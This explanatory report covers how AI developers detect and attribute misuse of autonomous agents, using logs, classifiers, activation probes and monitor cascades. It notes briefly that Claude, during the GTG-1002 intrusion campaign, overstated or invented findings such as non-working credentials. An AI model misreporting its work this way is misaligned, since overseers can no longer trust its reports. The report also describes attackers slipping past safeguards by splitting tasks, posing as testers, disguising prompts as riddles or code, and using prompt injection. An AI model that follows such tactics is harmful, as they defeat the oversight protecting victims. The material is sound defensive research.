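# How AI developers detect and attribute malicious use of autonomous agents from their own logs

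## What agents are and what a developer's logs record

Companies that serve AI models over the internet keep records of how people use them. Some people use the models to break into networks, defraud strangers or publish propaganda. They increasingly do this through agents, systems in which a model works through a long task with little human help. Staff at the developers search the records for such use and try to work out who is behind it. Their work borrows from tracing cyberattacks and catching payment fraud, but AI developers can often read the attacker's working notes, which a victim's network team or a bank usually can't.

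In 2026, a group of customers of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, loaded the firmware of a network security appliance into a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into something a person can read. Thousands of decompile calls followed, many of them back to back. The model suggested where the code might be weak, wrote an attack, tested it on a laboratory copy of the product and edited it until it worked. A security researcher doing ordinary work could leave the same trail, but this group also had a separate workflow in which it tried to break into appliances of the same kind belonging to several governments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) labels the group GTG-10007 and describes it as Chinese-speaking, probably based in Changsha, with two undergraduates among its operators.

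### Agents, scaffolds and tool servers

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call a tool, read the result and choose its next step. The scaffold is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and tasks. One scaffold can direct many agents at once, and a subagent is an agent that receives its work from another agent. GTG-10007 used a lead agent that split reconnaissance among subagents running in parallel.

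A session is one continuous exchange with a model and has its own context. The model retains no information from one session to the next unless the scaffold supplies it. GTG-10007's scaffold saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that a new session could continue an unfinished campaign.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a model to tool servers, which provide its tools. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the traffic in an application that uses MCP. The user submits a task. The client, the part of the scaffold that coordinates the work, requests a list of available tools from the MCP service and sends it to the model with the task. The model returns a plan of tool calls, and the client runs them and sends the results back in a new prompt. This exchange between client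 and model repeats until the model has a final answer, which the client delivers to the user.

When an agent scans a network, the model writes a request for the scan, the operator's software runs it, and the output returns to the model as text. The developer's logs therefore contain the model's requests and the results the software sends back. These logs hold a lot of detail, but they don't directly record the software's traffic with the target. Some services divide the work somewhat differently. OpenAI, for instance, can run code in containers on its own machines and connect a model to remote MCP servers, though those servers belong to third parties with their own data retention rules.

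### The layers of the record

Account details are the most obvious layer. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history for its consumer services. These details can identify a person, and a card or phone number that appears on two accounts links those accounts. They are also easy to fake. Operators in Anthropic's cases used foreign phone numbers and rotated their accounts. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, automated sign-up for exchanges and marketplaces, using bots to fill in the forms, commercial services to solve the CAPTCHAs, and further automation to get through the identity checks. The same actor also lured victims to lookalike verification pages and kept the verified sessions after the victims completed real identity checks.

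Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reported that Anthropic may ask users of its consumer plans for government identification and biometric data from July 2026, with business subscriptions exempt. This would make accounts harder to get, but it would not stop attackers from using stolen API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer's software to the developer. The account details behind a stolen key are genuine, but they identify the victim rather than the attacker.

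The logs also record network and device data: the internet address, browser, operating system, device identifiers and time zone. These give a rough location and can show that two accounts share a machine. An operator can replace the address with a virtual private network (VPN) or with a residential proxy, which sends traffic through somebody's home connection. Special browsers can make each account appear to use a different device, and client software sends its name and version in a line of text that anyone can edit. GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, rotated stolen keys through a local proxy so that the requests mixed with those of the keys' owners. However, a disguise is harder to maintain for months than to set up. An operator using the alias frkoo, whom Anthropic suspects of working with the ShinyHunters extortion group, exposed the address of a staging server and several access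 tokens for Telegram bots.

The developer itself measures the time and size of requests. These measurements can show whether a person or a program is sending the requests, what hours the operator works and how much work the agents are doing. GTG-10007, for example, ran thirteen collection agents as a scheduled job. An operator can obscure these patterns by adding random delays or spreading requests over more accounts, but both have drawbacks. Delays slow the agents down, and speed is much of the reason for using them.

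The content layer consists of prompts, tool calls and tool results, and it reveals more about an operation's purpose than any other layer. In another of Anthropic's cases, GTG-54002, a single account mass-produced political articles for about 70 fabricated news sites. All its prompts specified the same structured output, with formatted HTML, an exact character limit and three or four internal links per article. Such uniform requests are more typical of an automated publishing system than of a journalist asking for help.

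An operator can easily lie about the purpose of a task. A Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to score its staff's articles for political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and continued scoring. The task itself is harder to disguise, because the model has to read an article to rewrite it. An operator can split the task into harmless-looking pieces, but the model still has to process them.

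A developer can also trust its record of tool calls more than its record of tool results. The model writes the calls, so the developer's copy is exact. The operator's software supplies the results and can trim or alter them before sending them. Zhang and colleagues recommend that application builders log the source of every retrieved document, the format of every tool's output and the place where outside text enters the prompt. A model developer usually gets the assembled prompt and cannot independently check where its parts came from.

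The deepest layer consists of activations, the numbers that the model's network computes as it processes text. A small classifier can read them while the model runs and score, for example, how strongly a request concerns malware. The operator never sees these numbers and can only try to shift them by changing the wording. But activations take up a lot of storage and are lost when the request ends. If the developer did not compute a score at the time, it can later search only the text, if that was saved.

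### What each access route leaves behind

The developer of a chat app can see a user's account, device, network address and conversation together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) confirms that the company keeps prompts and outputs from its consumer plans, whether customers use the website, the phone app or its coding tool, Claude Code.

Logs from coding tools are richer in one respect, because the files and command outputs that the agent reads pass through the model. What the developer keeps depends on how the user signed in. A person running Claude Code on a consumer plan leaves the record just described. If the program instead uses the API, which lets software call a model directly, retention follows the setting of the customer's workspace. If it uses cloud credentials, retention follows the cloud account's setting, and Anthropic notes that retained data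 then stays with the cloud provider.

A developer can see which customer is using its API, but often not that customer's users. If a company builds a homework app on a model and somebody abuses the app, the requests come from the company's server under the company's key. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use, which may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs.

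Third-party clouds divide the record between two firms, and each cloud divides it differently. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon currently keeps the prompts and outputs of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, its service for renting models, and may have its own staff review them. The model's developer receives none of this content. For some other Claude models on Bedrock, nobody keeps the content. The arrangement for Claude in Microsoft's Foundry is nearly the reverse. According to Microsoft, Anthropic processes the prompts on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. For the models it sells directly, Microsoft does its own analysis of prompts and outputs for signs of abuse. Google Cloud applies its own abuse monitoring to Claude and can share logs of certain advanced models with some partner developers.

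When an operator moves a scaffold from Anthropic's API to Bedrock, Anthropic can no longer see the content, but Amazon can. On Foundry, one company can read the prompts and another manages the customer's identity. Unless the firms share information, neither has the full set of layers.

Customers with a no-retention contract leave the fewest records. The developer discards their prompts after processing them, so automated checks have to judge each interaction alone. Some administrative records remain. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* explains that changes to users, keys and settings stay on record whatever the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to recover some of the missing information without reading the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for patterns across related interactions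 and shows OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account and the flags go to the customer's staff. That should work well against someone who has stolen the customer's key. It helps much less if the customer's own security staff are involved in the misuse, which is presumably one reason to restrict such contracts to approved customers.

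### What no log contains

Even a complete log records only what happens on the developer's own platform. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and that it relies on open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting to learn what happened next. The log may contain an article and an instruction to publish it, but it won't show whether anyone read the article. Logs can also miss the planning that precedes an operation. In the Central African case, the operator's reused templates suggested to investigators that most of the planning happened offline, before any prompt reached Claude.

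A developer's logs also omit work done on other models. GTG-50029's subagents checked findings from several different AI models, so Anthropic's logs held only part of the job. The same limit applied to GTG-1002, the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in which Claude subagents worked through MCP tool servers. With an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, the operator can run everything on private machines, and no developer has a log. A careful operator might do the incriminating steps on such a model and use a commercial one only for hard steps that look innocent. The commercial developer would then see only a customer asking difficult programming questions.

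### Detection, attribution and how to score a detector

Detection means deciding that activity is probably harmful, and attribution means deciding who is responsible, with a stated level of confidence. A developer can detect harmful activity without attributing it, and detection alone is often enough to close an account. In the GTG-54002 case, Anthropic identified the harmful activity and removed the account, then firmly attributed the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that appeared to change its politics to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic could not confirm which clients had commissioned the articles, and it found no evidence that a government was directing them.

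The standard measures of detection are easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose a developer runs a detector over all 100,000 of its accounts, 100 of which are malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless accounts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of accounts that are malicious, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of malicious accounts that the detector flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that the detector flags, 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

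In this example, a detector that catches 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones is still wrong in about eleven of every twelve alarms, because innocent accounts far outnumber malicious ones. If only 10 of the 100,000 accounts were malicious, the same detector's precision would fall below 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% in the original example would raise precision to about 47%. All these figures also depend on the unit of counting, since one operator may hold fifty accounts and one account may contain a thousand sessions, nearly all of them unremarkable.

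A developer can estimate precision by reviewing the accounts it flagged. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the ten missed accounts in the table look like any others and the developer doesn't know there are ten. Outsiders sometimes report accounts the developer missed. Anthropic first identified the Central African network after a tip from INPACT's All Eyes On Wagner project, which investigates Russian influence operations.

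## Signals in timing, volume and tool use

The easiest signals to collect are the developer's own measurements of when requests arrive, how large they are, how many sessions run at once and which tools the model calls. These signals are often ambiguous because many harmless customers also run fast, busy agents. The GTG-1002 campaign of September 2025 produced nearly all of them, but the attackers still broke into several networks.

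### GTG-1002 as the logs recorded it

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found a group using Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, though outside researchers have disputed how much of this account the published evidence supports.

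An operator entered a target, and the scaffold then ran Claude on several targets in parallel, with a separate context for each. Claude ran on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that includes security tools, and used those tools through MCP servers. In one example, Claude scanned the target's systems, listed the services running on them and found a flaw that let an outsider send requests through the target's own web server. It wrote an attack for that flaw, confirmed that it worked and produced a report. After a person read the report and approved the break-in, Claude broke in and began listing internal services. This sequence took Claude one to four hours and the person two to ten minutes.

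The data theft followed a similar pattern. Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, mapped its tables, extracted password hashes, created a backdoor account, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. This took two to six hours, and a person then spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists the steps, most of which are also standard practice for human intruders.

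At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations a second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic reads as a sign that the model was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic estimated from the tempo, volume and pattern of activity that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but gave no formula. In the two examples above, humans accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time, so the estimate looks more like a judgement about who did the work than a measurement of time.

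Claude also kept structured notes throughout on the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and how far each attack had progressed. These notes let the operators resume after an interruption or hand the work to a colleague. They are useful to investigators, but they aren't reliable evidence that an attack succeeded, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work.

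Detection came late, despite this much unusual activity in the logs, because the operators made the work look legitimate. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The scaffold gave each subagent one narrow job, such as scanning a server or checking a credential, so requests reviewed one at a time would have looked like routine security work. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, and investigators then needed ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts as they found them. The company did not publish how long the group had been active before detection.

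### Turning a signal into a number

To use an observation such as "several operations a second" in a detector, a developer needs a feature and a baseline. A feature is a quantity that software can compute the same way for every account, and a baseline is a record of the feature's normal values.

Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* works through an invented case. Emma Martin, an employee who is about to join another company, normally opens about 99 rows of customer data a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44. One day her account opens 4,151. The usual measure of surprise is the z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

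z = (4,151 − 99) / 36.44 ≈ 111

If daily counts followed a bell curve, a z-score above 3 would occur about once in 700 days. Real activity has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so a threshold of 3 would raise false alarms more often. Salesforce also recommends adjusting for seasonal patterns, since sales staff open far more records at the end of a quarter. Its example then adds a burst of eleven requests in 58 seconds and a type of record that the account had never opened before, and combines the features into one score using a weighted sum.

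A model developer can treat the signals from GTG-1002 in the same way.

| Signal | Feature to compute | Harmless work with high values |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Requests per second, at the peak and sustained over an hour | Almost any busy agent |
| Parallel sessions | Most sessions active at once on one account | A coding agent with subagents |
| Unattended hours | Longest run of tool calls without a new human message | Overnight software testing |
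| Data read against text written | New input divided by output | Searching a large codebase |
| Resumed campaign files | Share of a session's opening text that matches earlier sessions | Standing project notes |
| Order of tool calls | How rarely each call follows the previous one in normal sessions | Authorised security testing |

Some of these features, such as the ratio of reading to writing, are easy to compute wrongly. A scaffold usually sends the whole history of a session back to the model at every step, so a simple count of input includes the same text many times. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the session contains 100,000 tokens of new material, but the requests add up to about five million. A developer who counted all of them would mostly be measuring session length.

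Unattended time is hard to measure because a program may have written the messages marked as coming from the user. Regular start times suggest a program, since people don't start work at exact intervals. In another of Anthropic's cases, GTG-20006, an actor whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage ran scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage with nobody present. One way to detect such a schedule would be to measure how much the gaps between start times vary. Legitimate jobs, such as a company's nightly backup, can be just as regular.

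Output size can be just as regular. A lone operator in Bangladesh, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-54006, ran a program that requested fabricated news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts. The batch stayed the same as the operator rotated through 29 accounts. A developer could look for this pattern by measuring how much the number and format of outputs vary between requests.

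The order of tool calls takes the most work to analyze. One simple method sorts the calls into kinds, such as reading a file, scanning a network or trying a password, and counts how often one kind follows another in normal sessions. A session with many rare transitions then gets a high anomaly score. Many agents read a configuration file and then edit some code, but few take a password from the file and try it on twenty other machines.

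Tool names and timings may not be enough to detect an attack. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) found that a detector limited to metadata was insufficient. The paper's own detector turns a whole session into a graph and classifies it using the tool names, the arguments the model passed to the tools and the responses that came back. It can only run after the session ends, so it is better suited to investigating an attack than to stopping one in progress.

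### What 832 banned accounts can show

GTG-1002 was an extreme case, and developers also need to know which signals distinguish serious attackers in general. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, selected because they had enough detail to classify. The study summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, which groups attackers' techniques under 14 broad tactics. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

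Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the threat (including the actor's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection), 35 for how much the model and the interface could contribute to the harm, and 30 for actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these points, whereas security teams traditionally multiply such factors, so that a zero for any one makes the total zero. Suppose somebody builds working malware with Claude and has no known victim yet. With 30 points for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact, the account scores 60 by addition and zero by multiplication. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

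Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Some 574 used it to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those 54 had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that was nearly as strong a marker of high risk.

Two traditional measures were weak predictors of the risk score. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27, so each accounts for only 7 or 8% of the variation. GTG-1002 scored the full 100 with 30 techniques, yet several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold, which chained the techniques together and let Claude carry them out with little supervision. ATT&CK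 has no entry for that kind of orchestration, so a count of techniques doesn't capture it. Anthropic is developing separate signals for long autonomous runs and for attacks that work through MCP servers.

Part of the ten-point gap for lateral movement may come from the scoring. Anthropic's classifiers and investigators supply much of the score, and they would probably rate an intruder inside a live network as more serious than somebody writing malware at home. The result is still a reasonable guide to which case an investigator should open first.

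A bigger limitation is that Anthropic had banned every account in the sample. About 80% of them used Claude Code, but that doesn't make Claude Code or, by the same reasoning, lateral movement suspicious unless it is much less common among harmless accounts, and the study has none. Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from 832 malicious accounts alone, or recall from a sample that leaves out the attackers Anthropic missed. The sample also over-represents whatever the existing safeguards were good at catching. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above, from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year.

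A random sample of accounts in good standing, summarised and classified in the same way, would do much to fix this, but it would also mean examining the work of people nobody suspects.

### Whose normal behaviour?

Setting a baseline means choosing whose behaviour counts as normal. Banks and employers have usually compared each user with that user's own past behaviour. Agents make another comparison possible, and it may work better.

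Salesforce's Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. In the talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), two Salesforce security data scientists, described a system that monitors about 1.8 million prompts a day and raises fewer than 30 alerts. The system tracks what the agents do with data, and nobody reads the customers' prompts. It builds a baseline for each user, agent and customer organisation, and combines the deviations from all three.

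*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* argues for the agent baseline on the grounds that an agent's logic is more constrained than a person's behaviour, and so easier to predict. This makes unusual sessions easier to detect. Suppose a user and an agent each read an average of 100 records per session, with a standard deviation of 80 for the user and 10 for the agent. A session that reads 200 records has a z-score of 1.25 against the user's baseline, which is not unusual, and 10 against the agent's. The agent baseline can also prevent false alarms. If an employee in sales starts using an agent made for accounting, nearly everything about the session is new for that employee but may be normal for the agent.

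The features that worked best were simple: how many times a session called the database, how much of the available data it read, and whether it opened sensitive or rarely used fields. The team also measured how complicated each database query was, expecting thieves to write complicated ones. This failed because the agents write the queries, so the measure mostly reflected the agent's design. A more basic problem was that early logs didn't record which user or agent had caused each event.

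*When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026), the speaker's own summary of a talk, describes a proof of concept that computed more than 30 features from system logs and used k-means clustering to find unusual agents. K-means groups cases around central points, so an agent far from the centre of its group stands out. The features included data access, query wording, internet addresses and content filter output. Huang also found that agents' profiles differed from those of human users, which is a reason not to judge either by the other's baseline.

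The figure of 30 alerts a day is weak evidence of accuracy, because a team can get almost any number of alerts by moving the threshold. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* describes adjusting the detection logic to reach a desired volume. At the time of the talk, the team was still working on a way to record whether past alerts had been correct, and without those records the precision is unknown.

It's also unclear how well the method would work for a model developer. Salesforce hosts the agents and knows which is which, but a model developer may see only a customer's API key that several agents share. It would then have to distinguish the agents by their system prompts and tool lists. That seems feasible, since most scaffolds send both with every request, but an operator can change either one.

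More seriously, Salesforce is mainly looking for misuse of agents built for honest work, whereas GTG-1002 built its agents for the attack. If an agent has stolen data since its first day, more theft would not deviate from its baseline. A developer has to compare such an agent with other customers' agents, as clustering does. A baseline is more useful against an attacker who takes over an established account. The ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, used one stolen API key for about three weeks, and their intrusions could have stood out against the owner's earlier work.

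Detection also has to be fast. Salesforce's analysts expect about 14 days of noisy results from each new agent, so an operator who opens a new account every week would never leave this warm-up period. The pilot system took 12 to 24 hours to raise an alert, but Anthropic found that in one intrusion, ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

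### Penetration testers and coding agents

A rule that flags any account with several requests a second, ten sessions at once and three hours without a human message would have caught GTG-1002. It would also flag the far more numerous software teams that leave groups of coding agents running unattended. Anthropic described the tempo of GTG-1002 as physically impossible for people. That is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but it is poor evidence of crime and gets weaker as more people hand long tasks to agents.

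The order of tool calls is a better signal of misuse for coding agents. An agent fixing a web shop has little reason to scan another company's network addresses or try stolen passwords on several servers. But agents that administer computers do log in to one machine after another, which can look a lot like lateral movement from the tool calls alone.

Penetration testers are much harder to separate from attackers. Companies hire them to break in, so a legitimate test goes through scanning, exploitation and the reuse of credentials in roughly the order that GTG-1002 followed. Testers and attackers also use the same software. GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source testing tools, and Anthropic found that GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI. A tester and an attacker who run the same framework will leave similar sequences of calls.

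The choice of targets may help more than the sequence in telling an attacker from a tester. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, adapting a single successful method to each. A testing firm would need permission from all of them in the same week. The end of an operation can also help. A tester usually only has to prove that data is accessible, while GTG-1002 downloaded it in bulk and sorted it by intelligence value. Neither clue is decisive, because some researchers look for one flaw across many companies and some tests include a simulated theft. Both clues also require the developer to know who the target is and what the agent took, which can't be determined from timing and volume.

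Documents and claims in a session don't prove that the user is an authorized tester. Testers work from a scope document that lists the systems they may attack, but GTG-50020 also kept a scope file for each target, and the operators of GTG-1002 said that they worked for security firms. Anthropic now routes higher-risk dual-use work through what Guru and colleagues call the Cyber Verification Program, so that defensive practitioners can keep using its models for that work. The program adds evidence about the customer that request counts can't provide.

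Some people do both legitimate security research and criminal hacking. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies that the affiliate had infiltrated and extorted.

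## Signals in prompts, actions and model activations

Request counts can show that a program is scanning thirty companies' servers, but not whether the companies asked for the scan, which the content of the log sometimes shows. Logs are far too long for people to read in full, so developers use three kinds of automatic monitor: text classifiers trained to detect misuse, general-purpose language models that read the log, and probes, which read the activations of the model serving the customer.

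### Trained text classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic builds a text classifier. Staff write a set of rules, called a constitution, that defines harmful and acceptable content. A language model then generates many example prompts and answers of both kinds. The developer varies these examples, adds a large pool of harmless text, and trains the classifier on all of this text to estimate how likely a new text is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. When a new threat appears, staff can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

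The 2025 system used one classifier for the customer's prompts and another for the model's answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around it. One was to scatter the words of a question among the functions of a computer program and tell the model to reassemble them. The other was to make the answer unintelligible without the prompt. In one illustration, the question is a riddle about how to make "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the answer is a disguised recipe for hydrochloric acid.

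Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. Hired attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found about 19 serious weaknesses per million attempts in the old system and 9 in the new one, but those rates are based on only 13 and 2 weaknesses. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

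Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions when they were asked plainly, but 49% and 32% under two disguises of this kind.

### Language models as monitors

A developer can also use an ordinary language model to judge the record. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function of the samples to evaluate and the context for evaluating them. Setting one up involves choosing a model, writing the criteria and a few worked examples into its prompt, turning its reply into a score or label, and checking the results against human judgements. This requires no training, so a developer can start looking for a new kind of scam the same day. The model can also generate an explanation of its score, which an investigator can use as a starting point.

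The main drawback is the computation required, because a monitor that rereads the whole session after each new message processes the early messages many times. Storing the results of earlier reading reduces this computation but doesn't remove it. A judge also reads text that the attacker wrote, and Al Masoud and colleagues describe attacks that use this text to manipulate the verdict.

### Probes

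A probe uses work that the served model has already done. As the model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of activations. The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into that range. The developer runs labelled exchanges through the model and adjusts w and b until harmful exchanges score high and harmless ones score low.

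This is difficult because the label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would teach the probe to give that paragraph a middling score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe already scored as most suspicious, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger an alarm. Both changes improved detection.

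Probes need very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. In earlier work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the served model.

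A probe only works on the model it was trained on, so each new model needs a new one. Probes can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tested probes on cyberattack misuse, found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. This is a serious weakness when monitoring agents, whose sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

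### Running the cheap monitor first

A developer can combine the monitors in a cascade, in which a cheap one checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a costlier one. The first monitor can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share e of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is:

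C = c₁ + e × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade in which the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe, which passed on about 5.5%. The table applies the formula to a million exchanges, counting one run of the second-stage classifier as one unit of compute.

| Design | First stage | Second stage | Total |
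|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second-stage classifier on everything | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Small classifier first, 10% passed on | 333,333 | 100,000 | 433,333 |
| Probe first, 5.5% passed on | about 0 | 55,000 | 55,000 |

The first stage accounts for 77% of the cost in the middle design, so a cheaper second stage would save little. Replacing the small classifier with a probe cuts the total cost by a factor of about eight, consistent with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. Their full system was about 40 times cheaper than the original exchange classifier, partly because they also switched to a newer model and ran it more efficiently.

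The team ran the final version silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it would have refused 0.05% of exchanges. For exchanges that reached the second stage, the system combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Keeping the probe's score helps because the two monitors tend to make different mistakes. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight questions.

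A cascade can't catch harmful exchanges that its first stage misses. If the first stage passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Developers therefore set the first threshold low and accept the extra computation. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research roundup, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now use cascades that start with a probe.

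### The Iris Cyber Probe

Constitutional Classifiers++ was tested on questions about weapons. Detecting a break-in by an agent is a different problem, since one session may contain hours of ordinary work and a few harmful steps. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe for this purpose, the Iris Cyber Probe, which the team at Reflection AI built on the company's own model, Beam.

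The training data came from 52,387 conversations. About half were from real deployments, a third came from an automated attacker that tried to talk agents into harmful tasks, and the rest came from outside suppliers. A language model split each conversation into chunks of one request, action or explanation. It then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk and labelled it harmful or harmless, or left it unlabelled if the answers were inconclusive. This produced just over a million labelled chunks, of which about 234,000 were harmful.

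The probe reads 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam and compresses them into 64 numbers. It then updates a small running memory, so each score depends on the earlier conversation as well as the current token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a text monitor. They used a separate dataset to choose thresholds at which each monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless traces, which are records of complete conversations. On new data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

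The gap nearly disappears when the task is to decide whether a trace contains any harm. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful traces and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. This comparison is probably more relevant to a developer deciding which accounts to investigate. The probe is mainly better at finding the harmful step within a long session, although it also caught more harmful traces when false alarms were limited to 1% (80.2% to 64.9%).

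Two features of the test favour the probe. First, it flagged chunks more readily at the 5% setting, including 10.8% of harmless ones, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. It still led when Alfano and colleagues compared the two at equal false-positive rates. Second, the same labelling process produced the probe's training data and the test answers, so the probe could learn that process's criteria for harm from a million examples, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt.

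With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on its own graphics processor reduced Beam's output by 0.6%. Beam itself ran on four processors, so adding a fifth reduced output per processor by about 20%. When the probe shared the existing four, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Either arrangement seems affordable for a large developer.

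### Judging words or judging actions

Text monitors also differ in their instructions. Some are told to judge whether the conversation contains harmful content, and others whether the agent is doing something harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, University of Oxford, 2026) compares these approaches by testing 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts covering two threats. In decomposition, a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. In prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it, so the account holder may be the victim.

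Their main measure of accuracy is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three harmful transcripts score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 3 and 2, the harmful transcript scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

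| Monitor | AUC, decomposition | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reads everything, judges the intent of the requests | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Reads only the current message, judges the action in it | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The monitor that judged intent did slightly better than the others on decomposition but was close to chance on prompt injection. The test design helps explain the prompt injection result. In the harmless transcripts, the agent read the planted instruction and ignored it, so the malicious text was present in both groups and only the agent's behaviour differed. At every threshold, the intent monitor flagged at least 63% of the harmless transcripts.

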